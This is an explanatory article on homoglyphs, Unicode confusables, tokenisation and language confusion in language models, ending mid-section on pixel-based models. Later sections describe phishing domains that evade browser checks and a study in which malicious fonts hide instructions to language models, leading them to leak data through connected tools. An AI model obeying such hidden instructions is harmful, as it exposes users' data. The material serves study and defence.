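# Confusion between look-alike characters and between related languages in language models

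## Characters, scripts, tokens and languages

A language model is a computer program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Chatbots run on language models, as do many translation systems and text filters. These models make two related kinds of mistake when one piece of text resembles another. Words that look identical to a person can reach the model as different characters, so a filter may miss a word that a reader would recognise. A model can also mistake one language for another that shares its words, letters or grammar and, for example, answer a Malay question in Indonesian. Both mistakes arise from the way computers store writing.

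### From the screen to the byte

The English word "bank" contains the Latin letter "a", and the Russian word "банк", which means the same, contains the Cyrillic letter "а". The two letters look identical in most fonts, but computers store them as different numbers, 97 for the Latin letter and 1072 for the Cyrillic one.

The numbers come from the Unicode Standard, which the Unicode Consortium maintains and which aims to cover every modern writing system. Each number is a *code point*, conventionally written in hexadecimal (base sixteen) after the prefix "U+", so Latin a is U+0061 and Cyrillic а is U+0430. The standard has room for 1,114,112 code points. It does not fix what a letter looks like; the shape on the screen is a *glyph*, which comes from a *font*, the set of shapes that a type designer has drawn. One character can have several glyphs. For example, *General Structure*, the chapter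 of the standard that explains its design, notes that the italic form of the Cyrillic letter п customarily looks different in Russia and in Serbia. Characters that look the same or nearly the same but have different code points are *homoglyphs*, and their similarity depends on the font. The digit 1 and the small letter l are easy to distinguish in some typefaces but hard in Times New Roman, as Di Cristofaro notes in *Data interference* (2025).

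To store or send a code point, a computer must convert it into bytes, which are groups of eight zeros and ones. The usual encoding is UTF-8, which 98.3% of websites used in July 2024, according to figures that Di Cristofaro cites. UTF-8 stores each character in one to four bytes. The first 128 code points, which include the unaccented English letters and the digits, take one byte each. Latin a is the byte 61 in hexadecimal. Cyrillic а takes two bytes. The Unicode Consortium's *Conformance*, the chapter with the formal rules, gives the pattern 110yyyyy 10xxxxxx for two-byte characters. The code point of Cyrillic а, 1072, is 10000110000 in binary. The first five digits replace the y's and the last six replace the x's, which gives 11010000 10110000, or D0 B0 in hexadecimal. Chinese characters in common use take three bytes, as do the letters of Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The ornamental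 capital 𝔸, a mathematical symbol that people read as an ordinary A, takes four.

### Why some look-alikes have two numbers and others have one

A *script* is a writing system such as Latin, Cyrillic or Devanagari. Many languages can share a script, and a language can be written in more than one. The designers of Unicode used script to decide whether two similar letters should share a code point.

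Unicode gives letters from different scripts separate code points, even when they share a shape, sound and meaning. Latin o, Cyrillic о and Greek ο have three code points. The Unicode Consortium accepts the visual ambiguity because the letters belong to different scripts and because many older encodings already distinguished them. Merging characters by shape would also break the link between capitals and small letters. Three characters look like a capital D with a bar through it, but each has a different lower-case form. If they shared one code point, a program could not determine which small letter to produce.

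Languages that share a script use the same code points for the characters they have in common, and the stored text does not record which language it is in. English speakers call the letter Y "wye", the French call it "i grec" and the Germans "ypsilon", but its code point is U+0059 in all three languages. The character read as *zi* in Chinese, *ji* in Japanese and *ja* in Korean likewise has one code point, U+5B57.

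Homoglyphs exist because scripts are encoded separately. Related languages that share a script also share its characters, so nothing in the encoding marks which language a text is in. Software can catch homoglyphs more easily than it can tell such languages apart. A program can find a Cyrillic а in an otherwise Latin word by looking up the script of every character in Unicode's tables, though this check doesn't catch a digit 1 in place of an l. No table gives the language of a word, so software has to guess it from the words and letter sequences, a task known as *language identification*. The guess is least reliable for short texts and similar languages.

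People worried about homoglyphs in domain names well before there were chatbots. In 2001, Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher of the Technion in Israel described what they called the homograph attack, and registered a variant of microsoft.com containing Cyrillic letters to prove that it worked. Anyone who clicked on such an address would land on a stranger's site without seeing anything wrong. The Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* now calls such characters "confusable", and a separate technical standard covers how to detect them.

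Even simple software can have trouble with code points. Di Cristofaro ran a short sentence containing emojis and homoglyphs through three programs that linguists use to count words. A person counts eight units in it, but one program counted nine and the other two counted thirteen. The emojis account for part of the difference, since many of them consist of several code points displayed as one picture. Both emojis and homoglyphs cause miscounts because the programs count what is in the file rather than what a reader sees on the screen.

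### From bytes to tokens

Most language models process text as *tokens*, units that range from a single byte to a long word. A *tokeniser* cuts the text into these units before the model processes it. Developers usually choose the units by *byte-pair encoding*, which starts from single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and then counts again. The developers stop after many thousands of merges, and the units collected so far are the vocabulary.

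Suppose, for example, that a small sample contains "bank" five times, "banks" three times, "tank" four times and "ban" twice. The pair "a" and "n" occurs 14 times, more than any other, so "an" becomes the first new unit. After a recount, the most frequent pair is "an" followed by "k", with 12 occurrences, so the second new unit is "ank". The most frequent pair is then "b" followed by "ank", with 8 occurrences, so the third merge makes the frequent word "bank" a single token.

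Replacing the Latin a in "bank" with the Cyrillic а prevents all three merges, because each involves the Latin a. The tokeniser then returns five tokens (b, D0, B0, n and k) instead of one. A tokeniser that starts from all 256 possible bytes can represent any rare text in this way. Others start from characters and use bytes only for characters missing from the vocabulary. In practice, the sample will include Russian, where D0 and B0 appear together so often that they merge early, so the altered word might become three or four tokens, but still not the single token for "bank".

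The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers, its *embedding*, which it looks up by the token's place in the vocabulary. The shape of the letter plays no part in this. Before training, Latin a and Cyrillic а have no more in common for the model than a and q do. If a trained model treats them as alike, it does so because its training text contained enough cases where the one stood in for the other. (Some models also accept pictures of text, and there the shapes do count.)

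### Same look, same string, same meaning

Appearance, stored text and meaning can come apart in different ways, and studies of confusion usually concern one of these three:

| | On the screen | In the file | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs: Latin a, Cyrillic а | one shape | two code points | two letters of different scripts |
| A word form in two languages: *pagi* | one word | one string | "morning" in Indonesian, "stingray" in Tagalog |
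| One language in two scripts: Serbian *knjiga*, *књига* | two words | two strings | "book" |

Homoglyphs hide information from a human reader that the model still receives. Someone who looks at "bаnk" sees an ordinary word, while the model receives an unusual sequence of tokens. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model recovers the intended word.

The example of *pagi* comes from *Thank You, Stingray* (Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The title is roughly what the Indonesian greeting *selamat pagi*, "good morning", means in Tagalog. *Pagi* is the same four bytes (70 61 67 69) in both languages, so it has the same tokens and embeddings, and only the neighbouring words can show a reader or a model which meaning applies. Linguists call such pairs *false friends*. They need not share an ancestor. *Polisi* means "police" in Indonesian, from the Dutch *politie*, and "policy"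 in Malay, from the English word. Related words can also be spelled differently. Malay *baru* and Tagalog *bago* both mean "new" and come from one older word, but a regular sound change left one with an r and the other with a g. A model may therefore confuse two languages because they are related, or because they share borrowed vocabulary or an alphabet. Some false friends differ only partly in meaning. *Pelatih* means "trainer" in both Indonesian and Malay, but in Malay it can also mean "trainee".

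Serbian is the standard example of *digraphia*, the regular use of two scripts for one language. A Serbian reader recognizes *knjiga* and *књига* as the same word, but a file stores the first as six Latin letters in six bytes and the second as five Cyrillic letters in ten bytes, with no byte in common. Something similar happens when people type Hindi in Latin letters, which is a form of *transliteration*, the writing of a language's words in another script. The risk is the opposite of the one with *pagi*. The model may fail to connect two spellings of the same word, because it can learn the link only from its training text.

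### Training on unequal languages

Developers build a multilingual model by *pre-training* it on a very large amount of text in many languages, mostly from the web. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The model uses the same numbers for all the languages, so a small language can benefit from a larger relative. For example, much of what the model learns about Indonesian also holds for Malay. This sharing also makes it easy for Indonesian usage to appear in the model's Malay.

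English has far more training text than other languages, and many languages have hardly any. Developers often correct for this by sampling each language in proportion to its amount of text raised to a power below one. For example, if two languages make up 99% and 1% of the text, an exponent of 0.3 raises the smaller one's share of the training data to about 20%. If the total amount of training stays the same, the model then trains on each sentence in that language about twenty times. The imbalance also affects the tokeniser, which merges frequent sequences, so words in languages with little text tend to be split into more pieces.

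Official language support is also uneven. Of the seven languages that Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 officially supported English and German but none of the three from South-East Asia. The main tendency in their tests was for models to favour the language with more resources. Unequal training is the most obvious explanation, although testing finished models cannot by itself establish the cause.

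### Choosing the next token

To write an answer, the model produces one token at a time. It computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The number T is the *temperature*. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores, and a high one spreads it more evenly. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities or, in the strictest setting, always takes the most probable one.

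Suppose a model writing in Indonesian reaches a place where the next word should mean "because", which is *karena* in Indonesian and *kerana* in Malay. Assume each candidate is a single token, with invented scores of 3 for *karena*, 1.5 for *kerana* and 0 for the English "because", and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 79%, 18% and 4%. At 0.5, they are about 95%, 5% and well under 1%. Even a 5% chance of the Malay word matters in a long answer, which has many such places. If there are ten and the draws are independent, at least one Malay word appears in about 38% of answers at the lower temperature and about 85% at the higher one.

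The draws are not independent, because each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. One *kerana* makes the passage look a little more like Malay and may raise the probability of further Malay words, until the rest of the answer is in Malay. Researchers use the term *language confusion* when an answer is wholly or partly in a language that the user neither asked for nor would find appropriate. A mixed answer may be appropriate for the many bilingual people who routinely mix languages within a sentence (*code-switching*).

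## How look-alike characters are defined, scored and found in real text

A program that has to catch homoglyphs needs a rule for deciding whether two characters look alike. The Unicode Consortium's technical standard *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), or UTS #39, provides one. The standard reached version 18.0.0 in August 2026. It contains a long list of look-alikes, called *confusables*, and a procedure that uses the list to compare two strings and always gives a yes-or-no answer. Other researchers have measured similarity by degrees, and their scores can be used to test those answers.

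### From a string to its skeleton

Each line of the list pairs a character with its *prototype*, the character or sequence that represents everything of that shape. The prototype of the Cyrillic letter с is the Latin c, and that of the ligature œ is the two letters o and e. A character with no line in the list is its own prototype. Replacing every character in a string with its prototype gives the string's *skeleton*, and two strings are confusable if their skeletons are the same.

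Suppose someone registers the user name "раypal", in which the first two letters are Cyrillic and the other four are Latin. A program computes the skeleton in four steps:

1. It splits every accented letter into a plain letter and a separate accent. This name has no accents, so nothing changes.
2. It deletes characters that have no visible shape. (Hiding text with invisible characters is a separate technique.) Again, nothing changes.
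3. It replaces each character with its prototype, as in the table below.
4. It splits accented letters once more, because a prototype may contain one. Nothing changes here either.

| On the screen | Code point | Script | Prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| р | U+0440 | Cyrillic | Latin p |
| а | U+0430 | Cyrillic | Latin a |
| y | U+0079 | Latin | itself |
| p | U+0070 | Latin | itself |
| a | U+0061 | Latin | itself |
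| l | U+006C | Latin | itself |

The result is "paypal", entirely in Latin letters. The genuine name has the same skeleton, so the two are confusable. The string "paypa1", which ends in the digit 1, would also match, since the prototype of that digit is the small letter l.

Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so when a string mixes directions, the order of its characters on the screen can differ from their order in the file. The full procedure therefore starts by putting the characters into display order. A program can skip this step for text without right-to-left characters.

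The method is fast because a program computes one skeleton per name and looks for matches, instead of comparing every pair of names. It also produces some false alarms. If X is confusable with Y and Y with Z, then X counts as confusable with Z, even if nobody would mix them up. The dotless ı of Turkish, for example, counts as the same as the ordinary i because the two look identical once an accent is added on top. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that a measure of closeness would be more refined, but it would also need more computation and better data.

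### One script or several

The standard sorts confusable pairs by script. A string is single-script if all its characters share at least one script, and digits and punctuation marks count as belonging to every script. "Раypal" is not single-script because no script contains both its Cyrillic and its Latin letters.

*Mixed-script confusables* are two confusable strings that have no script in common, such as "paypal" and "раypal". If each string is also single-script, they are *whole-script confusables*. The standard's example is "scope" in Latin letters and "ѕсоре" in Cyrillic. "paypal" and "paypa1" belong to neither group, since both strings are Latin.

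Whole-script confusables, such as the all-Cyrillic "ѕсоре", are harder to catch because they don't mix scripts. Flagging every Cyrillic string that has a Latin double would also flag many legitimate words, because so many letters in the two scripts look alike. The Unicode Consortium recommends looking at the context. For example, "сігсӀе", the Cyrillic double of "circle", is unremarkable before the Russian ending .рф but might deserve a warning before .com.

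A ban on all mixtures of scripts would reject ordinary Japanese, which combines Chinese characters with two native syllabaries and often adds Latin letters. The standard therefore offers several levels of strictness. One level allows Latin letters together with the Japanese, Chinese or Korean scripts. A looser one allows Latin with any one other script in common use, except Cyrillic and Greek, which have the most letters that look like Latin ones. "Toys-Я-Us", whose Я is Cyrillic, passes only at a level that allows arbitrary mixtures.

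These exceptions let some look-alikes through. *ShamFinder* (2019), a study of look-alike domain names, gives the example of 工業大学, "institute of technology". Its first character, the Chinese ideograph 工 (U+5DE5), looks almost the same as the Japanese syllable sign エ (U+30A8). Japanese writers routinely use both kinds of character in the same sentence, so a rule about scripts doesn't block replacing one with the other, and browsers in 2019 had no way to detect it.

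### What is on the list

The list draws on several collections. Erik van der Poel ran a program over many fonts to find characters that have identical glyphs in the same font, and Mark Davis later did the same with Windows and Macintosh fonts. Volunteers from Google, IBM, Microsoft and other companies, including native speakers of languages with different writing systems, contributed more candidates. The compilers examined the candidates in common fonts, particularly those that operating systems use in their menus and address bars. They dropped pairs that always looked different at common sizes, and extended the rest so that if A is matched with B and B with C, A is also matched with C.

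Most of the gaps exist because the list is meant to protect names, such as user names and web addresses. Its compilers concentrated on characters that the standard recommends for names and paid little attention to scripts in limited use. The Unicode Consortium also notes that the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia still need work.

A line in the list can map one character to another character or to a sequence, but not a sequence to a sequence. The list therefore cannot record that some very common platforms draw two spellings of the Tamil word *shri* identically. One spelling uses the letter SHA and the other uses SA, which normally look quite different.

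Whether an accented letter counts as a look-alike is a matter of judgement. A French reader sees at once that é is not e, but someone who has never learned a language with accents may overlook the mark. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that confusability within a script depends heavily on the reader and "cannot be an exact science".

### Why normalisation is something else

Programmers often reach for *normalisation* when they meet strange characters. It solves a different problem. The letter é can be one code point (U+00E9) or two, a plain e followed by an accent mark (U+0301). Unicode treats the two as *canonically equivalent*, which means that they should always look and behave the same. The normalisation form NFC turns both into the single code point, and NFD turns both into the pair. (The first and last steps of the skeleton procedure use NFD.)

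The forms NFKC and NFKD also merge characters that are *compatibility equivalent*. Di Cristofaro explains that such characters share an abstract meaning but may differ in appearance or behaviour. Examples are the fullwidth letters of East Asian typesetting and the bold letters of mathematics. But Cyrillic а is a letter of another alphabet, not a variant of Latin a, so all four forms leave it unchanged.

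| Character | Code point | After NFKC | Prototype in the confusables list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ａ, fullwidth a | U+FF41 | a | a |
| 𝐚, mathematical bold a | U+1D41A | a | a |
| а, Cyrillic a | U+0430 | а (no change) | a |
| ſ, the long s of old books | U+017F | s | f |
| 𝐈, mathematical bold capital I | U+1D408 | I | l |

In the last two rows, the methods disagree because NFKC goes by what a character is, while the list goes by what it looks like. The software developer paultendo counts 31 such disagreements in *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*. If someone registers the name "ſteve", NFKC turns it into "steve" and reveals the clash with an existing user. The list instead gives the skeleton "fteve", which matches no existing user. None of the twelve detection systems that paultendo surveyed runs NFKC before looking up confusables, and four apply no normalisation.

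Normalisation can create a security hole if applying it twice gives a different result from applying it once. According to paultendo, Spotify disclosed in 2013 that attackers were taking over accounts this way. An attacker registered the name ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ in small raised capitals. Spotify's software converted it to "BIGBIRD" the first time and to "bigbird" the second time, so a password reset for the attacker's account applied to the real bigbird's account.

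Skeletons are meant for comparing strings internally, and they may change from one version of Unicode to the next. The Unicode Consortium warns against using them as a stronger form of normalisation. The Russian word *сор*, "litter", has the skeleton "cop", so a program that replaced a whole text with its skeleton would fill the Russian passages with Latin letters, corrupting genuine text along with the fakes. Normalisation itself is only a partial defence for language models, since it leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged.

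### Measuring similarity by degrees

Most graded measures start by rendering each character as an image. *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* (2020) reviews the early attempts. Roshanbin and Miller used data compression on about 6,200 characters. If two images are alike, compressing them together produces a file hardly larger than compressing one alone. Another group ran optical character recognition (OCR) software on the characters and noted which plain letter it reported. This method can distinguish only as many shapes as the software has learned to recognise, which was fewer than 128.

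*ShamFinder* uses a simpler measure. It draws each character as a black-and-white picture of 32 by 32 pixels and counts the pixels in which two pictures differ:

Δ = Σ |I₁(i, j) − I₂(i, j)|

Here I(i, j) is 1 if the pixel in row i and column j is black and 0 if it is white, so Δ = 0 means the pictures are identical. The study computed Δ for all pairs of 52,457 characters allowed in domain names, about 1.4 billion comparisons. It accepted a pair as homoglyphs if at most 4 of the 1,024 pixels differed. It discarded characters with fewer than ten black pixels, mostly punctuation and accents. About 13,000 pairs remained.

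Of the 627 pairs on Unicode's list that domain names permit, only 127 were also among the 13,000. The pixel count gave 26 look-alikes for the letter e, while the list had three. Part of the gap comes from different ideas of what counts as a look-alike. For the letter o, most of the pixel-based matches were accented versions of o, while most of the listed ones were round characters of other origins. Nearly 70% of the characters in the new collection were Korean syllables, which are of little use for imitating an English word.

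*ShamFinder* also asked paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare two characters side by side and rate them from 1 ("very distinct") to 5 ("very confusing"). The workers rated the pixel-based pairs as more confusing than the pairs on Unicode's list, which is direct evidence that pairs on the list vary in how alike they look. But the comparison favours the pixel-based pairs, because the study had selected them for being almost identical in one font, while a pair can enter Unicode's list through a different font or a chain of other characters. The task was also easier in one respect than spotting a fake address in real life, where victims see only the fake, with no original next to it.

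### One pair in eight fonts

A pixel count in one font says little about another. In *Your font choice is a security decision*, paultendo scored 903 pairs in 74 fonts with the *structural similarity index*, which compares two pictures in brightness, contrast and pattern and gives 1 for identical ones. The Greek letter ρ (rho) and the Latin p had these scores:

| Font | Similarity of ρ and p |
|---|---|
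| Copperplate | 1.00 |
| Verdana | 0.97 |
| Menlo | 0.97 |
| Arial | 0.91 |
| Tahoma | 0.78 |
| Georgia | 0.55 |
| Courier New | 0.49 |
| Zapfino | 0.17 |

Arial draws both letters as a plain stem with a bowl. Courier New adds serifs to the p and changes the proportions, and Zapfino imitates handwriting. Unicode's list has to apply one judgment to all these fonts. At paultendo's proposed danger threshold of 0.7, Arial has 239 dangerous pairs, Courier New 108 and Trebuchet MS 47. A low count can simply mean that the font lacks many of the characters. The threshold is a choice rather than a finding about readers. The data also come from a single developer, who used only macOS fonts and publishes a software library based on the data.

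*Whisper visual-confusables (v1.0)* (2026), a dataset published by the security firm Whisper Security, supports the same conclusion. The firm took candidate pairs from Unicode's list and drew them in the fonts that browsers use for the address bar on Android, Apple devices and Windows. It found 2,402 pairs that were confusable on at least one of these platforms, but only 400 of them (17%) were confusable on all three, so whether the other 83% are confusable depends on the reader's device.

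The list also omits some look-alikes, which can't be found using a dataset built from it. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo searched the rest of Unicode, except for Chinese and Korean characters, and found look-alikes from 96 scripts. Nearly half of them are simple vertical strokes from obscure scripts. Image scores also produce false alarms. Programs usually resize both characters to the same size before comparing them, so a tiny mark can match a large letter. In *When shape similarity lies*, paultendo found that 11.5% of the scored pairs had extreme differences in natural size, which readers would notice at once in a line of text.

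Unicode's list therefore works best as a broad first filter. It includes pairs that could fool somebody in some font, and it may lack a pair only because nobody has submitted it. A similarity score for the actual font can then rank the matches, but none of these scores predicts what a language model will do, because the model receives code points, not shapes.

### Homoglyphs in word counts

Linguists encounter homoglyphs when they count words in large collections of text, known as corpora. The three corpus programs that miscounted the units in Di Cristofaro's test sentence also miscounted the number of different units. A reader sees eight units but only seven different ones, because *love* appears twice. The programs reported nine, eleven and twelve different units. AntConc, which came closest, counted nine units and nine different ones, so it treated the two spellings of *love* as unrelated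 words.

A search for *love* in such a corpus would miss every instance written in ornamental letters. The error also affects other statistics, such as which words tend to occur together. Some disagreement is normal, since Brezina and Timperley found in 2017 that word counts from different corpus programs can differ by as much as 17%. Di Cristofaro wrote the test sentence to show how homoglyphs distort a count, so it doesn't show how many words they affect in an average corpus.

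### Two letters that pass Chrome's checks

Web addresses are where look-alikes have done the most visible harm. The internet's address system works with unaccented Latin letters, digits and hyphens, so a name in any other writing also has a form in those characters, its *Punycode*, which begins with "xn--". A browser can display either form. Punycode exposes fakes, but it makes every honest Russian or Greek address unreadable. The makers of browsers therefore write rules for when to show which, as Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* explains. (Chromium is the open-source project behind Chrome, Edge and Brave.)

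Under one rule, browsers display a domain name in Punycode if it mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters, so "аpple.com" with a Cyrillic first letter appears as xn--pple-43d.com. *Phishing with Unicode Domains* (xudongz, 2017) showed that a whole-script confusable got around this rule. Its example, "аррӏе.com", is entirely Cyrillic before the dot, and Chrome, Firefox and Opera displayed it unchanged. Chromium now displays a .com name in Punycode if it consists only of letters from a list of 29 Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones.

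In October 2026, Ian Muscat and Leanne Briffa of Have I Been Squatted, a service that looks for imitations of domain names, reported two characters that browser checks miss. The first is the Cyrillic letter ө. According to Tom's Hardware's *Typo-squatting attacks with major domains are still viable*, "аррӏө.com" passes because ө is missing from the list of 29 suspicious letters, and the check only catches names made up entirely of those letters. The second is ƙ, a Latin k with a hook, which gets past a different check that compares the skeleton of an address with those of popular sites. SC Media's *New characters allow lookalike domains to fool browsers* reports that this check does not process ƙ properly because the hook is not an accent. Unicode treats ƙ as one indivisible letter, so a program cannot strip the hook as it would strip the accent from é.

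Chrome can also warn users that they may have meant another site, but this warning fails for names with fewer than five letters or several changed letters. That may be why "niƙe.com" and "ƙicƙstarter.com" work so well as examples. IlSoftware.it's *Chrome non riconosce alcuni domini falsi* reports that Muscat and Briffa registered 20 demonstration domains imitating Apple, OpenAI, SpaceX and others. Mynavi News' *Chromeで偽サイトが正規サイトに見える恐れ、特殊なUnicode文字で保護機能を回避* (2026) adds that they tested versions up to Chrome 154, the latest at the time, and also found gaps in Gmail and Outlook.

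The finding is real but easy to overstate. At a large size, ө is clearly an oval with a bar across it, not an e. Google's *lookalike warnings*, a page for website owners, describes the aim of the checks as forcing attackers to use less convincing imitations, and by that standard "аррӏө.com" is a smaller failure than "аррӏе.com" was. None of these accounts includes a test of how many users the new addresses would fool. Imitators were also using the letter three years before the report, when Barnett (2023) listed "арріө.com" among registered look-alikes of famous brands.

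### How common is it?

SC Media estimates that there are 162,000 pairs in which an internationalised domain name resembles a plain one. Such a name is not necessarily fraudulent, because it may be an ordinary word in another language, or the brand's owner may have bought it to stop others from buying it. Muscat and Briffa recommend that companies buy domains that look like their own. Three of the ten heavily disguised domains that Barnett lists were set up to handle e-mail, which is suspicious but doesn't prove misuse.

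Any count also depends on the list of look-alike characters used. A survey whose list lacked ө would have missed "арріө.com". Browser test results likewise depend on which imitations are tested. Chromium caught 64.1% of the look-alikes in a 2020 study that Tom's Hardware cites, but that is a percentage of the imitations in the study, not of those that people actually encounter.

Homoglyphs are easiest to count in domain names, because researchers can obtain lists of registered names. Nothing comparable exists for chat messages, documents or the prompts that people send to language models. The reported cases show that people use homoglyphs to deceive, but they don't show how often a language model encounters such text.

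### Fake addresses and language models

Attackers can imitate an address using only plain Latin letters. Leong, in *Devious New Phishing Attack Exploits Font Illusion To Create Fake Login Pages*, describes fake Microsoft and Marriott sites whose addresses have "rn" in place of "m", as in "rnicrosoft.com". A check for foreign characters misses these addresses, and Chromium's rules for displaying foreign letters don't apply to them. Unicode's format could record the resemblance, since it allows a single letter to map to a sequence.

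In *BEYONDGLYPH*, a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Miao, Li and colleagues tested five techniques, most of which do more than swap single letters. One uses "rn" to imitate "m". Another replaces the full stop in "www.google" with a look-alike character, so that the whole string becomes a single name that a stranger can register under .com. A third registers the name "com" under an ending in a right-to-left script, which makes the address appear to end in .com. The other two insert invisible control characters or put the Punycode prefix "xn--" in front of an ordinary name.

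All 26 browsers tested were vulnerable to at least one technique. The "rn" trick worked in all of them and the right-to-left trick in 21. Nine of 12 social media apps led users to the fake sites without a warning. Of the 17 language models, 13 could retrieve web pages, and all 13 were vulnerable.

Miao and colleagues called any system "vulnerable" if it opened the fake address or retrieved its content without an explicit warning. Browsers are meant to open valid addresses, and "rnicrosoft.com" is valid. The language models' retrieval software works with the exact string, so the result doesn't show that a model mistook the fake site for the real one. The risk is that the model may build an answer from the fraudulent page, and a user who reads the answer may never look at the address. The poster is only a short summary, and it gives the number of domain services examined as 64 in one place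 and 68 in another.

### Fonts that lie

A malicious font changes the glyph without changing the code point, which is the reverse of a homoglyph attack. Every font contains a table that assigns a glyph to each code point, and a web page can supply its own font. If an attacker makes a font that draws s as r and n as a, the word "send" in the file appears on the screen as "read". A person sees this harmless word, but a language model given the page's text receives "send".

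The defences described so far don't work here because every code point in "send" is ordinary. Normalisation doesn't change the word, its skeleton is unremarkable, and it doesn't mix scripts. A program would have to inspect the font, or draw the page and compare the picture with the text.

In *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used such fonts to hide instructions to language models in web pages and other outside material. In one scenario, the model passed harmful content on to the user. In the other, it leaked sensitive data through tools connected by the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking models to other software. The hidden instructions could bypass the models' safety mechanisms, but the success rate varied with the sensitivity of the data and the wording of the instruction.

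## How tokenisers split look-alike text, and what that does to text detectors

Unlike a malicious font, a homoglyph changes the text that a language model receives, and the tokeniser may then produce several different tokens because of one replaced letter. Programs that try to recognise AI-written text depend heavily on those tokens, and many stop working when a small share of the letters is replaced.

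### One letter in "doctor"

OpenAI's GPT-4o tokeniser treats the English word "doctor" as a single token. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares how several tokenisers split this word and the typo "doctro". The first two rows below come from that comparison. The third is an illustration of how the GPT-4o tokeniser would probably split "doctor" with a Cyrillic о as the second letter.

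| Text | Bytes | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 64 6F 63 74 6F 72 | doctor | 1 |
| doctro (typing error) | 64 6F 63 74 72 6F | doct, ro | 2 |
| dоctor (Cyrillic о, illustrative) | 64 D0 BE 63 74 6F 72 | d, о, ctor | 3 |

As with "bank", the Cyrillic letter stops the tokeniser from assembling the whole word. The letters after it can still combine, and "ctor" is a plausible result because Comma's tokeniser, another in the comparison, splits "doctor" into "do" and "ctor". The typing error does less damage here because the misspelt word's letters are all Latin and the first four are still in order.

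The Cyrillic letter itself is ordinary. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) counts 1,439 Cyrillic tokens in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 4. In Russian or Ukrainian training data, о appears very often, but almost always among other Cyrillic letters and hardly ever between the Latin letters "d" and "ctor".

A replacement at the start of a word can produce stranger pieces, because many tokenisers join the space before a word to its first letters. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) gives an example in which a space and a Cyrillic а are split into one token holding the space and the letter's first byte, D0, and another holding its second byte, B0.

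### Unknown tokens, fragments, bytes and pictures

Tokenisers differ in how they handle text that is missing from their vocabulary. WordPiece, which Google's BERT models use, tries to build each word from pieces in its vocabulary. If it can't, it replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" token, and the model receives no information about the spelling. Altıntaş and colleagues found that the tokeniser of mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, did this to the correct Turkish form *ineğin* ("the cow's") but split the misspelling *inekin* into two usable pieces. A Cyrillic о would not normally produce an unknown token in a multilingual vocabulary, which has entries for Cyrillic letters, but a look-alike from a script with no entries could.

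Eleven of the 14 tokenisers in *TokSuite* fall back on bytes instead, so an altered word may reach the model in fragments. ByT5 reads bytes directly, so it has no multi-character tokens to break up. The Cyrillic о replaces one byte with two new ones and leaves the other five unchanged. However, ByT5 produces longer sequences, using 4.40 tokens for an average English word compared with 1.24 for GPT-4o's tokeniser.

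To compare these designs fairly, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenisers. Each had about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the same starting values wherever possible and the same budget of 100 billion tokens in five languages. The test questions were easy ones with a choice of answers, such as completing "The capital of France is". The researchers then altered the questions in dozens of ways and calculated the relative loss of accuracy:

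loss = (accuracy on clean questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on clean questions

A model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% therefore has a loss of about 0.11, which was the average for homoglyphs in English. The names below refer to the tokenisers, not to the companies' own models.

| Tokeniser | How it handles missing text | Vocabulary | Loss from homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
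| Phi-3 | fragments or bytes | 32,064 | 0.03 |
| XGLM | fragments or bytes | 256,008 | 0.03 |
| ByT5 | bytes throughout | 259 | 0.06 |
| mBERT | unknown token | 110,000 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-3 | fragments or bytes | 151,646 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 | fragments or bytes | 128,256 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | fragments or bytes | 200,000 | 0.14 |
| Aya | fragments or bytes | 255,029 | 0.28 |

The type of tokeniser predicts little here. Tokenisers that produce fragments had both the best and the worst results, and a large vocabulary had no consistent effect. Reading bytes helped, but no more than some ordinary tokenisers did. The small differences may also be due to chance. The English part of the benchmark has 1,180 examples of 42 kinds of change, or about 28 per kind, so one extra wrong answer can shift the loss by almost 0.04. Only Aya's result is far from the others.

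Ornamental letters, such as fullwidth, circled and raised ones, did much more damage, causing an average loss of 0.59. XGLM's tokeniser lost only 0.09 because it applies NFKC normalisation, which turns such letters into plain ones. But NFKC can't explain XGLM's good result on homoglyphs, because it leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged.

Newer models that read bytes don't necessarily share ByT5's strengths. The Byte Latent Transformer and Bolmo learn during training how to group bytes into longer units. Bolmo's smaller version had a loss of 0.23 on noisy English text, more than any of the 14 controlled models. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that learned grouping is a form of tokenisation and may inherit its weaknesses. The comparison is loose because these models also had different training data.

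### Models that read pictures of text

A pixel-based model receives text as an image cut into small patches. If a font draws look-alike letters such as Latin o and Cyrillic о identically, words that differ only in those letters give the model the same input. The Russian *сор* ("litter") and the English "cop", for example, can produce the same image, and the model can then distinguish them only by context.

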